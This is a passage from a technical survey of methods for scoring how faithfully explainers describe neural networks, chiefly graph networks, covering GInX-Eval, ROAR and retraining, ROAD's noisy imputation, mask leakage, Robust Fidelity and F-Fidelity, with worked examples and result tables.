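Suppose accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.5 in one step and is otherwise level. If this happens with the first 10% of edges, EdgeRank is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it happens between 80% and 90%, EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Rearranging the sum shows that EdgeRank equals the average GInX score over the nine removal levels, with the last one counted twice, minus the score for intact graphs. It is close to an ordinary area under the curve, so it mixes how well an explainer orders the edges with how informative they are. (The workshop abstract of *GInX-Eval* calls the second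 score HomophilicRank.)

*GInX-Eval* sets the limit on explanation size described earlier by taking the average size of the known right answer and rounding up to the next 10%. In BA-2Motifs, the house or ring makes up 21.6% of the edges, so the comparison is at 30%. In MUTAG (here a collection of 2,951 molecules), the accepted explanation covers 3.9% of the edges, so the comparison is at 10%. More than half of the edges removed under the accepted explanation are then arbitrary. BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain, has no accepted explanations, so *GInX-Eval* sets the threshold at 30%.

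The paper recommends deleting edges rather than giving them a weight of zero. Accuracy fell only about a tenth as much with zero weights as with deletion. In the version of GIN tested, the layer adds a term for the edge weight to the neighbour's state, so an edge with a weight of zero still passes on that state, which a model can learn to use.

### Control rankings before and after fine-tuning

*GInX-Eval* checks scores with three control rankings of edges: the known correct ranking, a random one, and the correct ranking inverted so that the least important edges come first. It first checks a form of ordinary fidelity, defined as 1 minus the absolute change in the true class's probability when the model is given only the explanation, so the best score is 1.

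The results were poor. The random ranking scored highest on BA-2Motifs. The inverted answer scored far higher than everything else on MNISTbin, a set of handwritten zeros and ones converted into graphs. The right answer scored only about 0.5 on every data set that had one, except Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring.

The paper attributes this to inputs outside the training distribution, but explanation size is probably part of the cause. The real explainers' explanations were cut to ten edges, while the control rankings were left at full size. In MNISTbin the correct explanation covers about 24% of the edges, so the inverted one keeps the other 76%. The random ranking gives every edge some weight. A model given most of the graph will usually repeat its prediction, whether or not the small explanations are outside the training distribution.

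The comparison with and without fine-tuning is more convincing, because at each level every ranking removes the same number of edges. It uses BA-HouseGrid, a set of artificial graphs in which the class depends on whether houses or grids are attached to a random base. The original model classified all test graphs correctly. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three rankings (correct, random and inverted), even though the inverted ranking first removes edges unrelated to the class. With fine-tuning, accuracy no longer fell under the inverted ranking. It still fell sharply under the correct ranking once 10% of the edges were removed, and under the random ranking after 20%.

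On MUTAG, too, removing uninformative edges lowered accuracy only when the model hadn't been fine-tuned. The paper also says that fine-tuning reduced the loss from removing the accepted explanation, but it gives the fine-tuned model's loss at 90% removal as 0.18 in one passage and 28% in another. The loss without fine-tuning was 0.25, so only the 0.18 figure would support the claim.

### A random order that is hard to beat

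Under *GInX-Eval*, several established graph explainers (Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, RCExplainer, PGExplainer, and occlusion) did no better than a random order. At the comparison thresholds, the gradient methods and occlusion had the lowest scores on every data set except Benzene. GNNExplainer and a few others were competitive with both the random order and the correct explanation. Under ordinary fidelity, the gradient methods and occlusion had ranked above GNNExplainer.

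The random order is an odd baseline here, because on every data set but Benzene it did about as much damage as the correct order. This makes sense if breaking a pattern anywhere is enough to hide it. A house in BA-2Motifs has six edges, and if each edge has a 30% chance of removal, all six survive in only about 12% of cases (0.7 to the power of 6). An explainer that concentrates on the wrong part of the graph can leave every house intact, and so do less damage than a random order.

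A score below random therefore still counts against an explainer, because the model could do without its top-ranked edges more easily than without randomly chosen ones. A score equal to random is weak evidence either way, because the correct explanation often scores the same.

### The retrained model is a different model

An explanation describes one trained model, while ROAR measures what new models can learn without the removed parts. In the earlier example of two thermometers that always agree, a model that reads only thermometer 1 has an obvious correct explanation. If an evaluator removes thermometer 1 from all the data and retrains, the new model reads thermometer 2 and loses nothing. The correct explanation gets the worst possible score. (Whether it deserves one depends on the dispute over what "reliance" means.)

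Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but reply that a fall in accuracy is still informative, especially in comparison with a random order. If retrained models do badly without certain pixels, those pixels were very likely useful to the original model too. But the random rectangles weaken this reply, because they lowered accuracy far more than random pixels did, even though the rectangles had no connection to any model.

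Song and colleagues also prove that a ranking can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the model. Suppose an input has two independent features and the class depends only on the first, but the model relies on the second. If an explainer correctly names the second feature, ROAR removes it, and the retrained model can still classify every input correctly from the first. A rule that always names the first feature, regardless of the model, gets a better score because the retrained model can then only guess.

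*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) accepts the objection and makes a narrower claim, that retraining measures how faithful an explainer is for a type of model on a given task, not for one particular model. This may be enough for someone choosing an explainer, but not for someone who doubts the explanation of a single prediction.

Fine-tuning stays closer to the original model because it starts from that model's weights, although it can still change all of them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and freezes everything except the final layer. The frozen layers compute the same features as before, and only the step from those features to a class can adapt. The model therefore can't learn new features that make use of an input the original model ignored.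 However, the frozen layers still receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so some of the original distribution problem returns.

### Redundant inputs

As with the thermometers, when several parts of any input carry the same information, accuracy after retraining may not fall until all of them are removed. An explainer that correctly identifies the one the original model used can then look useless.

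Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many removal levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would show where a group of redundant inputs ends. This works if the ranking puts the whole group near the top, but a faithful ranking need not do so when the model uses only one input from the group.

Retraining results on graphs are ambiguous in the same way. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) retrained graph networks after removing the edges that explainers had identified as most important, and accuracy remained high. The paper concludes that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. That may be right, but accuracy would also remain high if the remaining edges carried the same information as the removed ones.

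For text models, Madsen and colleagues propose a remedy called Recursive ROAR. A model might rely on "great" to classify the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." In the first round, the evaluator replaces "great" with a mask token and retrains the model, which can still recognise a positive review from "liked". Ordinary ROAR would keep removing words in the original order, where "liked" may come late. In Recursive ROAR, the explainer produces a new ranking based on the retrained model, which should now put "liked" near the top.

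On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, recursive ROAR matched the curve for the correct order of importance, and ordinary ROAR did worse. When the task was to detect diabetes from long medical records, the gradient beat a random order only under recursive ROAR.

The results also varied a great deal between models, and no explainer was best in every case. Madsen and colleagues score an explainer by the area between its curve and the random one. A score of 0% means the explainer is no better than random, and 100% means the model immediately does as badly as it does with every word masked. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9% with an LSTM, an older type of language network, and 56.7% with RoBERTa.

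Recalculating the ranking deals with redundancy but strengthens the first objection, because every ranking after the first round explains a retrained model and is not the one a user of the original model would see. The method removes words in steps of 10%, so it can miss redundancy within a step. Removing one word at a time would avoid this but require far more training.

### When the removed region reveals the class

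A retrained model can learn from the shape of the removed region as well as from what remains. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, and the evaluator paints it black. The position of the black patch still reveals the correct side, so the retrained model classifies every image correctly and the good explainer gets a bad score.

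They describe the problem using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which largely determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second term is the information the mask contains about the class, and the last is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image.

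In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. The rest of the image adds nothing once the mask is known, so the first term is 0. The mask alone determines the class, so the second term is 1. With a black patch, anyone who sees the image can read off the mask, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the evaluator instead filled the patch to blend into the background, the image would no longer show where the object had been. Knowing the mask would then add a full bit, and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be after a correct removal.

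The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one explainer's masks, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

Masking words can leak the label in the same way. If an explainer marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, the evaluator masks it there but leaves it in positive reviews that say "not bad". A retrained model can then treat any remaining "bad" as a sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly in one task after 60% of the words were masked, which shouldn't happen if masking only removes information. They point out that under ROAR such a leak can make an explainer look worse than it is, but not better. If the evaluator instead keeps the top-ranked parts and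 removes the rest, the leak can make the explainer look better than it is, because high accuracy then counts in its favor.

A network retrained on reduced graphs could also learn the class from which edges were removed. If an explainer cuts the nitro bonds of mutagens and unrelated bonds in other molecules, and the loose oxygen atoms stay in the graph, the network could learn that loose oxygen means "mutagenic". The control test on MUTAG may have a related leak. The accepted explanations mark groups in mutagens only, so the inverted ranking preserves something specific in one class and arbitrary edges in the other. This difference could account for some of the accuracy that returned with fine-tuning. BA-HouseGrid is less prone to this leak because graphs of both classes have a marked pattern.

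### ROAD

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak with noisy linear imputation, the neighbour-based filler mentioned earlier, which makes filled-in pixels harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Because some neighbours may also be missing, the method solves one system of equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that fit the formula exactly. A network trained to find the filled-in pixels made almost no mistakes when they were all one fixed colour, but many more with this filler.

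They tested the filler with eight explainers on CIFAR-10 and compared how different tests ranked the explainers. The table gives the rank correlations (1 means the same order).

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
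| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings of the explanation methods. For example, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients ranked worst among four related methods when the evaluator removed the most important pixels first, but best when the evaluator removed the least important pixels first. With the new filler, it ranked best in both orders.

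Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because of the results in the last two rows. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses the new filler and tests the original model. Scoring one explainer took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Experiments on the larger photographs in Food 101 supported the same conclusions.

ROAD also avoids the objection about explaining one model and testing another. But the case for it rests on agreement between tests, which can come from a shared bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring the importance maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than for ROAR. Evidently, compact regions keep their advantage even when the filler is harder to detect. Rong and colleagues themselves note that perfect agreement between the two removal orders might not be desirable, since an explainer can be better at finding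 irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

The filler also depends on neighbouring pixels having similar values, which is why *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) treats ROAD as a method for images only. A missing chemical bond, for example, can't obviously be replaced by an average of its neighbours.

### Evidence against the class

Cai and colleagues offer another reason why standard explainers do worse than a random order. Many explainers give negative scores to parts of the input that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts first, so the negative ones stay until the end, and they can be very informative. For example, some strokes in a handwritten "7" could also form a "1", so an explainer may give them negative scores for "7". Once the positive strokes are gone, a retrained model can learn that the remaining "1" means "7".

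Cai and colleagues' results for integrated gradients on handwritten digits depended heavily on whether the test removed or kept the top-ranked pixels. When they removed the top-ranked 90%, retrained models were still 97.0% accurate, compared with 78.6% when pixels were removed in a random order, so the explainer did far worse than chance at finding the pixels the models needed. When they kept only the top-ranked 10%, retrained models reached 99.0%, the best result of any explainer they tried. They recommend keeping the top-ranked parts, or ranking parts by the absolute value of their scores.

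This fits the earlier finding that squaring the scores helped. Mask leakage could produce a similar pattern, though, because the outline of the selected pixels may reveal the digit, which would help in the second test and hurt in the first. The argument also depends on expecting integrated gradients to be the best of the three explainers in the small experiments. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did about as badly as a random order, even in the recommended tests. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in integrated gradients, but someone who didn't share their expectation could equally well doubt the tests.

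Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and found that this barely distinguished the explainers. Cai and colleagues respond that the earlier comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones and so made ROAR look better at distinguishing explainers than it is.

### The cost of retraining

The original ROAR experiments trained 2,700 ResNet-50 models, five on each of 540 altered data sets, including those that kept the top-ranked pixels. Retraining also requires an explanation for every training example, whereas an ordinary fidelity curve requires explanations only for test examples. For slow explainers, producing these explanations can be a bigger obstacle than training the models. *GNNX-BENCH* could obtain SubgraphX explanations only for test graphs, and warns that its retraining results for that explainer are unreliable because they are based on so few graphs.

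Graph networks are usually small enough to make retraining practical. *GInX-Eval* reports about 67 seconds to fine-tune a GIN on MUTAG. With ten removal levels and five repetitions, this comes to a little under an hour per explainer. The paper still recommends the method only as an occasional check on other scores.

Cai and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning only the final layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes through it, is 100 times faster than full retraining. The evaluator still has to adapt a model for every explainer and every removal level. Fine-tuning a single model once on inputs with random parts missing would avoid this.

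## Removing only a random part of the explanation

An evaluator can also keep a reduced graph close to the training data by removing less. Zheng and colleagues propose Robust Fidelity, in which the evaluator removes a random tenth of the explanation instead of all of it, repeats this with many random draws, and averages the change in output. The evaluator doesn't change the model. In a later method, F-Fidelity, the evaluator also removes only a limited part of the explanation, but first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing.

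### A small subgraph that settles the prediction

Zheng and colleagues start from a definition of a good explanation that doesn't involve removing anything. Let G be a random graph from the data distribution, Ŷ the class the model predicts for it, and S the explanation. The explanation is good if

I(Ŷ; G | G contains S) ≤ ζ, and S has at most s edges on average

Here I is mutual information, the quantity Rong and colleagues used to describe mask leakage. The condition means that once we know a graph contains S, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the prediction. The numbers ζ and s limit that remaining information and the size of the explanation, respectively. For example, if a model predicts "mutagenic" for every molecule with a nitro group, knowing that a molecule contains the group is enough to know the prediction.

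The definition refers only to real graphs that contain S, not to S on its own, so it is true to the data in the sense discussed earlier. Under this definition, the thermometer is therefore a perfect explanation, even though the model ignores it.

A parallel definition uses the true label instead of the model's prediction, so it defines an explanation of the task rather than of the model. The two explanations can differ. For example, the empty graph perfectly explains a model that always gives the same answer, however hard the task is. Zheng and colleagues prove that the definitions nearly coincide for accurate models, provided that any graph containing S also has S as its explanation. They consider this true of the accepted explanations in MUTAG, but a molecule with both a nitro and an amino group would violate the condition, since each group would have to be the whole explanation.

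Nobody can compute this mutual information for realistic data, because there are too many possible graphs. Fidelity scores are substitutes for it, and a good substitute should rank explainers in the same order as the mutual information would.

### When ordinary fidelity ranks correctly

Zheng and colleagues prove that ordinary fidelity does this in one special case, where every graph on a fixed set of nodes can occur and each edge is present independently of the others. A graph belongs to class 1 exactly when it contains a particular subgraph, and the model classifies every graph correctly. The explainer returns that subgraph with probability p and otherwise returns nothing.

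Take a graph in class 1. If the explainer returns the subgraph, removing it changes the output from 1 to 0 and keeping only the subgraph preserves the output, so Fid+ is 1 and Fid− is 0. If it returns nothing, Fid+ is 0 and Fid− is 1. The average of Fid+ minus Fid− is therefore

p × (1 − 0) + (1 − p) × (0 − 1) = 2p − 1

which rises as the explainer improves.

These assumptions remove the distribution problem. If edges are independent, any set of edges is a possible graph, including the subgraph on its own. The model is also assumed to be right about every graph, however rare. Neither assumption holds in practice, because chemical bonds depend on one another (each atom can form only a limited number of bonds) and a trained model is accurate on average, not on every graph. The result also covers only explainers that are either exactly right or return no explanation, whereas real explainers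 are usually partly right.

### Removing a random tenth

Robust Fidelity changes both scores:

robust Fid+ = average of f(G) − f(G without R), where R includes each edge of S with probability α₁

robust Fid− = average of f(G) − f(S plus K), where K includes each edge outside S with probability α₂

In the paper's formulas, α is the chance that an edge enters the random sample, although the paper calls it an erasure probability. The evaluator removes the sample in Fid+, so α₁ is the probability of removing an edge of the explanation. The evaluator keeps the sample in Fid−, so α₂ is the probability of keeping an edge outside the explanation.

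If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the evaluator removes either the whole explanation or everything else, and the scores are the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. If α₁ is 0 and α₂ is 1, the graph stays intact, which avoids the distribution problem, but both scores are 0 for every explanation and can't be used to compare them. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9 and average over 50 draws. For a 19-bond molecule with a five-bond explanation, the robust tests run the model on 18.5 and 17.6 bonds on average, compared with 14 and 5 in the ordinary tests.

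The earlier classifier shows the benefit. It answers "house" only if the graph contains a house and has at least 20 edges. Suppose a graph has 26 edges, six of them in the house, and compare the correct explanation with an incorrect one made up of ten edges outside the house.

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.002 |
| Ten other edges | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

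The ordinary scores can't tell the two explanations apart, because each test either breaks the house or leaves too few edges. The robust scores favour the house clearly. All six of its edges survive a 10% chance of removal in 53% of draws (0.9 to the power of 6), so the prediction changes in the other 47%. Removing a tenth of the ten other edges almost never takes the graph below 20 edges. (The paper's own example uses a ring through all the nodes instead of a house. It concludes that a random explanation beats the correct one on ordinary fidelity, but by the paper's definitions they tie there as well.)

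Zheng and colleagues also argue mathematically that the robust scores rank explainers correctly if a model's reliability declines gradually as graphs become less typical. The result holds only in a limit where the graphs grow without bound, the removed share shrinks towards zero, and the model becomes nearly perfect close to the typical graphs. The proof also has a gap, because it shows that a lower bound on the score rises with the explainer's accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that the score itself rises, so the experiments are better evidence.

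### Damaged copies of the right answer

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues took accepted explanations and damaged them by known amounts. They removed between 0 and 90% of an explanation's edges and added between 0 and 90% of the edges outside it, with ten random versions of each combination. They measured the damage by edit distance, the number of edges that have to change to restore the accepted explanation. As the edit distance grows, a good Fid+ should fall and a good Fid− should rise, so their ideal rank correlations with edit distance are −1 and 1.

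The experiments used BA-2Motifs, MUTAG (the larger collection) and two artificial tasks in which the model classifies individual nodes. Tree-Cycles is a large binary tree with 80 rings attached, and Tree-Grid has three-by-three grids of nodes instead of rings.

| Network and data set | Fid+ (ideal −1) | Robust Fid+ (ideal −1) | Fid− (ideal 1) | Robust Fid− (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
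| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight cases. Ordinary fidelity does well on BA-2Motifs and for the GIN on MUTAG, but elsewhere it is often close to useless. For the GCN on Tree-Cycles, Fid+ tends to rise slightly as the explanation gets worse.

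Zheng and colleagues computed each correlation at a fixed share of added edges and then averaged the results, because fidelity scores, including the robust versions, reward large explanations. Within each correlation, the explanations differ only in how much of the right answer is missing. The table therefore shows that the robust scores detect missing edges, but not that they penalise irrelevant ones.

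For the GIN on Tree-Grid, every score ranks the explanations almost exactly backwards, giving better scores to those that lack more of the grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed to classify whole graphs, may generalise poorly when it classifies nodes. But this GIN was right on 97% of test nodes, compared with 94% for the GCN, and the robust scores worked for a GIN on the other node task. The GIN may instead recognise the grid nodes by something other than the complete grid. If so, the accepted explanation is wrong for this model, and the scores may be right. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it assumes that an accurate model uses the annotated edges.

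The choice of α₁ also matters. For the GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation turned positive once α₁ exceeded 0.2, so removing even a third of the explanation brought the old problem back. Without a known right answer, an evaluator can't directly find the safe range, but can check it indirectly by measuring how far the reduced graphs are from intact ones. Zheng and colleagues did this on BA-2Motifs with their autoencoder, and graphs missing a tenth of the relevant edges fell among the intact ones.

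The repeated draws make the method slower. Scoring the accepted explanations for the GCN took 49 seconds instead of 3 on BA-2Motifs, and 302 instead of 57 on MUTAG. The average score was already stable with ten draws, so an evaluator could save much of this time by stopping there.

### What a light removal misses

When α₁ is small, most draws remove no edge or just one edge that matters, so the score is roughly a sum of single-edge effects:

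robust Fid+ ≈ α₁ × Σ [ f(G) − f(G without e) ], summed over the edges e in S

This explains the near-perfect correlations. If removing each edge of the correct explanation lowers the output a little, an explanation that contains fewer of those edges scores proportionally lower. This also makes Robust Fidelity less reliable when parts can substitute for each other.

Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the model predicts "mutagenic" if at least one is intact. An explanation with both groups contains four bonds. Ordinary Fid+ is 1, because removing all four bonds changes the prediction. If each bond instead has a 10% chance of removal, each group breaks in 19% of draws and both break in only 3.6%, so robust Fid+ is 0.036. The sufficiency score has the same problem. A useless explanation, such as a single bond in a carbon ring, has an ordinary Fid− of 1, but its robust Fid− is about 0.036,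 which is nearly perfect, because at least one nitro group usually stays intact. Robust Fid− in effect measures whether a little damage outside the explanation changes the prediction, so a low score no longer shows that the explanation is enough by itself.

The differences can be small in practice too. These are the robust scores for the two graphs on which ordinary fidelity had slightly or clearly preferred an uninformative explanation:

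| Graph and explanation | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, accepted | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2Motifs, uninformative | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG, accepted | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG, uninformative | 0.056 | 0.352 |

The accepted explanation now scores better on both measures in both graphs, but its Fid+ lead for the molecule is only 0.036. Its Fid− there is surprisingly high. The model's probability fell by 0.303 even though the model received the whole accepted explanation and about 90% of the other edges. Either the model uses those other edges, or removing even a few edges disrupts its prediction.

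### F-Fidelity: one round of fine-tuning and a cap

Some models lose a lot of accuracy when even a small share of the pixels is removed. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, classified 73.2% of intact test images correctly. With a random 5% of the pixels set to zero, its accuracy fell to 56.7%, and with 10% to 41.8%. Removing only part of an explanation won't give reliable scores for a model like this. Removing a fixed share, such as half, also still removes a lot of pixels if the explanation covers most of the image.

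Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, address both problems:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with random parts, up to a share β of the input, set to zero.
2. For Fid+, remove a random share α of the explanation. For Fid−, remove a random share α of everything outside it. In either case, never remove more than the share β of the whole input.
3. Repeat step 2 with 50 random draws and average the fall in the copy's accuracy.

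By default α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels, so β caps the removal at 102 pixels. If the explanation covers 5% of the image, or 51 pixels, the evaluator removes 25 of them. If it covers half the image, α alone would allow 256, but the cap reduces this to 102.

After fine-tuning, the ResNet was 73.1% accurate on intact images and 73.0% accurate with 10% of the pixels missing. The fine-tuning doesn't use the explainers, so the copy can't learn to tell an image's class from its mask, as a retrained model can in ROAR. The same copy can also be used to score every explainer. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, comparing two explainers took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Each further explainer would add about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and about 3,700 with ROAR.

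The cap matches the amount of damage in the test to the amount in training, but not its location. Random masks scatter the missing pixels over the whole image, while the test takes them all from the explanation. If the explanation is one compact region, the test may remove half of it, a pattern the copy would almost never have seen. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch in graphs of facts, where a model predicts missing links between entities. It trains a second network, on graphs with edges missing, to judge candidate explanations while the explainer is learning. Existing methods drop every edge with the same probability, but *RAW-Explainer* is more likely to drop edges farther from the entities whose link is being predicted, because explanations tend to lie close to those entities.

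### Heatmaps with known amounts of noise

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on heatmaps from an established explainer, mixed with random noise at six levels from 0% to 100%. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the correct order is known. They scored each version at explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the image, took the area under the curve, and correlated it with the noise level. The table shows these correlations for Fid+ and the ResNet on CIFAR-100, where −1 is ideal.

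| Starting explainer | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |

For Grad-CAM, ordinary fidelity and ROAR rank the heatmaps in nearly reverse order, with the noisiest scoring best. F-Fidelity is the only method with the right sign, but −0.60 among six versions still leaves some in the wrong order. With LayerCAM, a related explainer, F-Fidelity again comes first, but its result is only −0.26. Zheng and colleagues present this as confirming the Grad-CAM result, but a score that weak would be a poor guide to which of two heatmaps is better.

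The reversal under ordinary fidelity probably comes from the shape of the removed areas. Grad-CAM highlights compact regions, and noise scatters the top-ranked pixels across the image. Scattered holes disturb a convolutional network a great deal even when they hide little, so the noisier heatmap causes the larger drop. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to leakage and to possible trouble training the new models.

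For Fid−, however, all four methods reached the ideal correlation of 1.00 with all three explainers. Ordinary Fid+ was also nearly ideal, at −0.97, for Grad-CAM on Tiny-ImageNet, so the Fid+ failure isn't general to Grad-CAM or to photographs. For an LSTM on Boiler, a data set of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults, Fid+ was fine under every method, but the correlation for Fid− was 0.22 with ordinary fidelity, 0.53 with Robust Fidelity and 0.86 with F-Fidelity.

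Ordinary fidelity already did well in the text tasks. Zheng and colleagues used the film reviews in SST-2 and the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, with an LSTM and a small transformer for each. For SST-2, the correlation for ordinary Fid+ was −1.00 with the LSTM and −0.94 with the transformer. For BoolQ, it was ideal with both. (The paper prints the BoolQ values as +1.00, but they conflict with its other entries and are probably missing a minus sign.) F-Fidelity was very slightly worse than ordinary fidelity for the LSTM on SST-2 when averaged over individual explanation sizes.

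These text models also lost little accuracy when words were missing. The LSTM's accuracy on SST-2 fell only from 82.5% to 79.8% with 10% of the words set to zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first checking a model's accuracy on randomly masked inputs, and using ordinary fidelity if accuracy stays high. This check is quick and sensible, but it covers only light masking, and Hase and colleagues found large distortions when they removed more of the text. Ordering six noise levels is also easier than comparing two good explainers.

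### Reading the explanation size off the curve

Zheng and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the F-Fidelity curve shows how large the explanation should be.

Suppose an input has 100 elements, 20 of them important, and the explainer ranks those 20 first. The evaluator removes half of the explanation at random, up to a cap of 10 elements. At an explanation size of 10, they remove 5 elements, all important. At 20, they remove 10, again all important. At 50, the cap still limits them to 10, and only 20 of the 50 elements are important, so the expected number of important elements removed is 10 × 20/50 = 4. This expected number is highest at an explanation size of 20, which is the number of important elements in the input.

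The peak is this sharp because the cap starts to apply at exactly the true size. The table shows the expected number of important elements removed with this cap and two others.

| Explanation size | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With a cap of 5, the curve is flat from 10 to 20, and with a cap of 20 it is flat from 20 to 40. Each flat stretch runs between the true size and the size at which the cap starts to apply, which is the cap divided by α. The evaluator knows the cap and α, so they can calculate which end is the true size. They can also vary the cap and see which end doesn't move.

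According to the theorem, Fid+ never decreases as the explanation grows to the true size, and never increases once the explanation is larger than both the true size and the point where the cap applies. This result requires strong assumptions. The elements must fall into tiers of importance, and the prediction must depend only on how many elements of each tier remain. Losing one element of a higher tier must matter more than losing any number from lower tiers. The explainer must rank the tiers correctly, and the fine-tuned copy must give the true class probabilities for any input within the cap.

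The assumption about counts fails for the two nitro groups. Removing two important bonds from one group leaves the other intact, while removing one from each breaks both.

Under the same ideal conditions, ordinary Fid+ would also reveal the size. The number of important elements removed would rise to 20 and then stay there, so the curve would level off at the right point. In practice, ordinary Fid+ keeps removing more of the input beyond that point, and the growing distortion could hide the bend.

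Zheng and colleagues checked the theorem on coloured images of handwritten digits, which they cropped and rescaled so that the digit filled 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the image. The curves had flat stretches whose ends matched the predictions, but they bent gradually instead of turning sharply because some digit pixels matter more than others. This is an easy case because the digits stand out from their background. In a photograph where importance declines smoothly from the centre of an object outwards, the important region may have no single size to recover.

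### A stand-in for the model

F-Fidelity tests explanations on the fine-tuned copy, which is similar but not identical to the model they describe. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on intact inputs from 50.3% to 46.9% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and raised it from 82.2% to 86.4% for a convolutional network on Boiler. Zheng and colleagues found that the copy agreed less with the original as β increased. They recommend a moderate β, such as 0.1, and show a few Grad-CAM heatmaps that look much the same for both models.

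Like the models that Hase and colleagues trained on reduced inputs, the fine-tuned copy may learn to rely on more of the input than the original does. In the thermometer example, it could learn to use thermometer 2 when a mask hides thermometer 1. An explanation that correctly names thermometer 1 would then score lower than it should.

A weak signal makes it harder to separate good explainers from mediocre ones. Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the plain gradient on Tiny-ImageNet. On Fid+, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 and the gradient 0.202. The gap was wider on Fid−, where Grad-CAM scored 0.055 and the gradient 0.105. They count this result as a success because they expect Grad-CAM to give more focused heatmaps, but nobody knows which method describes this ResNet more faithfully.

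The tests with known answers have a related weakness, since they damage explanations only at random. Random noise replaces informative parts with arbitrary ones, and any score that responds to lost information can detect this. Real explainers make more systematic errors, such as always highlighting sharp outlines or missing the background. The tests also assume that the starting explanation is good. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow but the heatmap marks the dog, some noise would improve the explanation, and a score that penalised the noise would be wrong.

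Removing fewer edges also leaves open what should count as removing an edge. Di Mauro and colleagues note that both methods change only how the evaluator perturbs the input, so an explainer that removes edges in the same way as the test may keep its advantage.

### Random subgraphs in AIM

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, use random sampling in AIM, a broader framework of ten measures. They want to compare explanations across different models, including graph networks designed to be interpretable. The raw outputs of different models aren't on the same scale, so AIM's sufficiency and necessity scores record only whether the predicted class changes.

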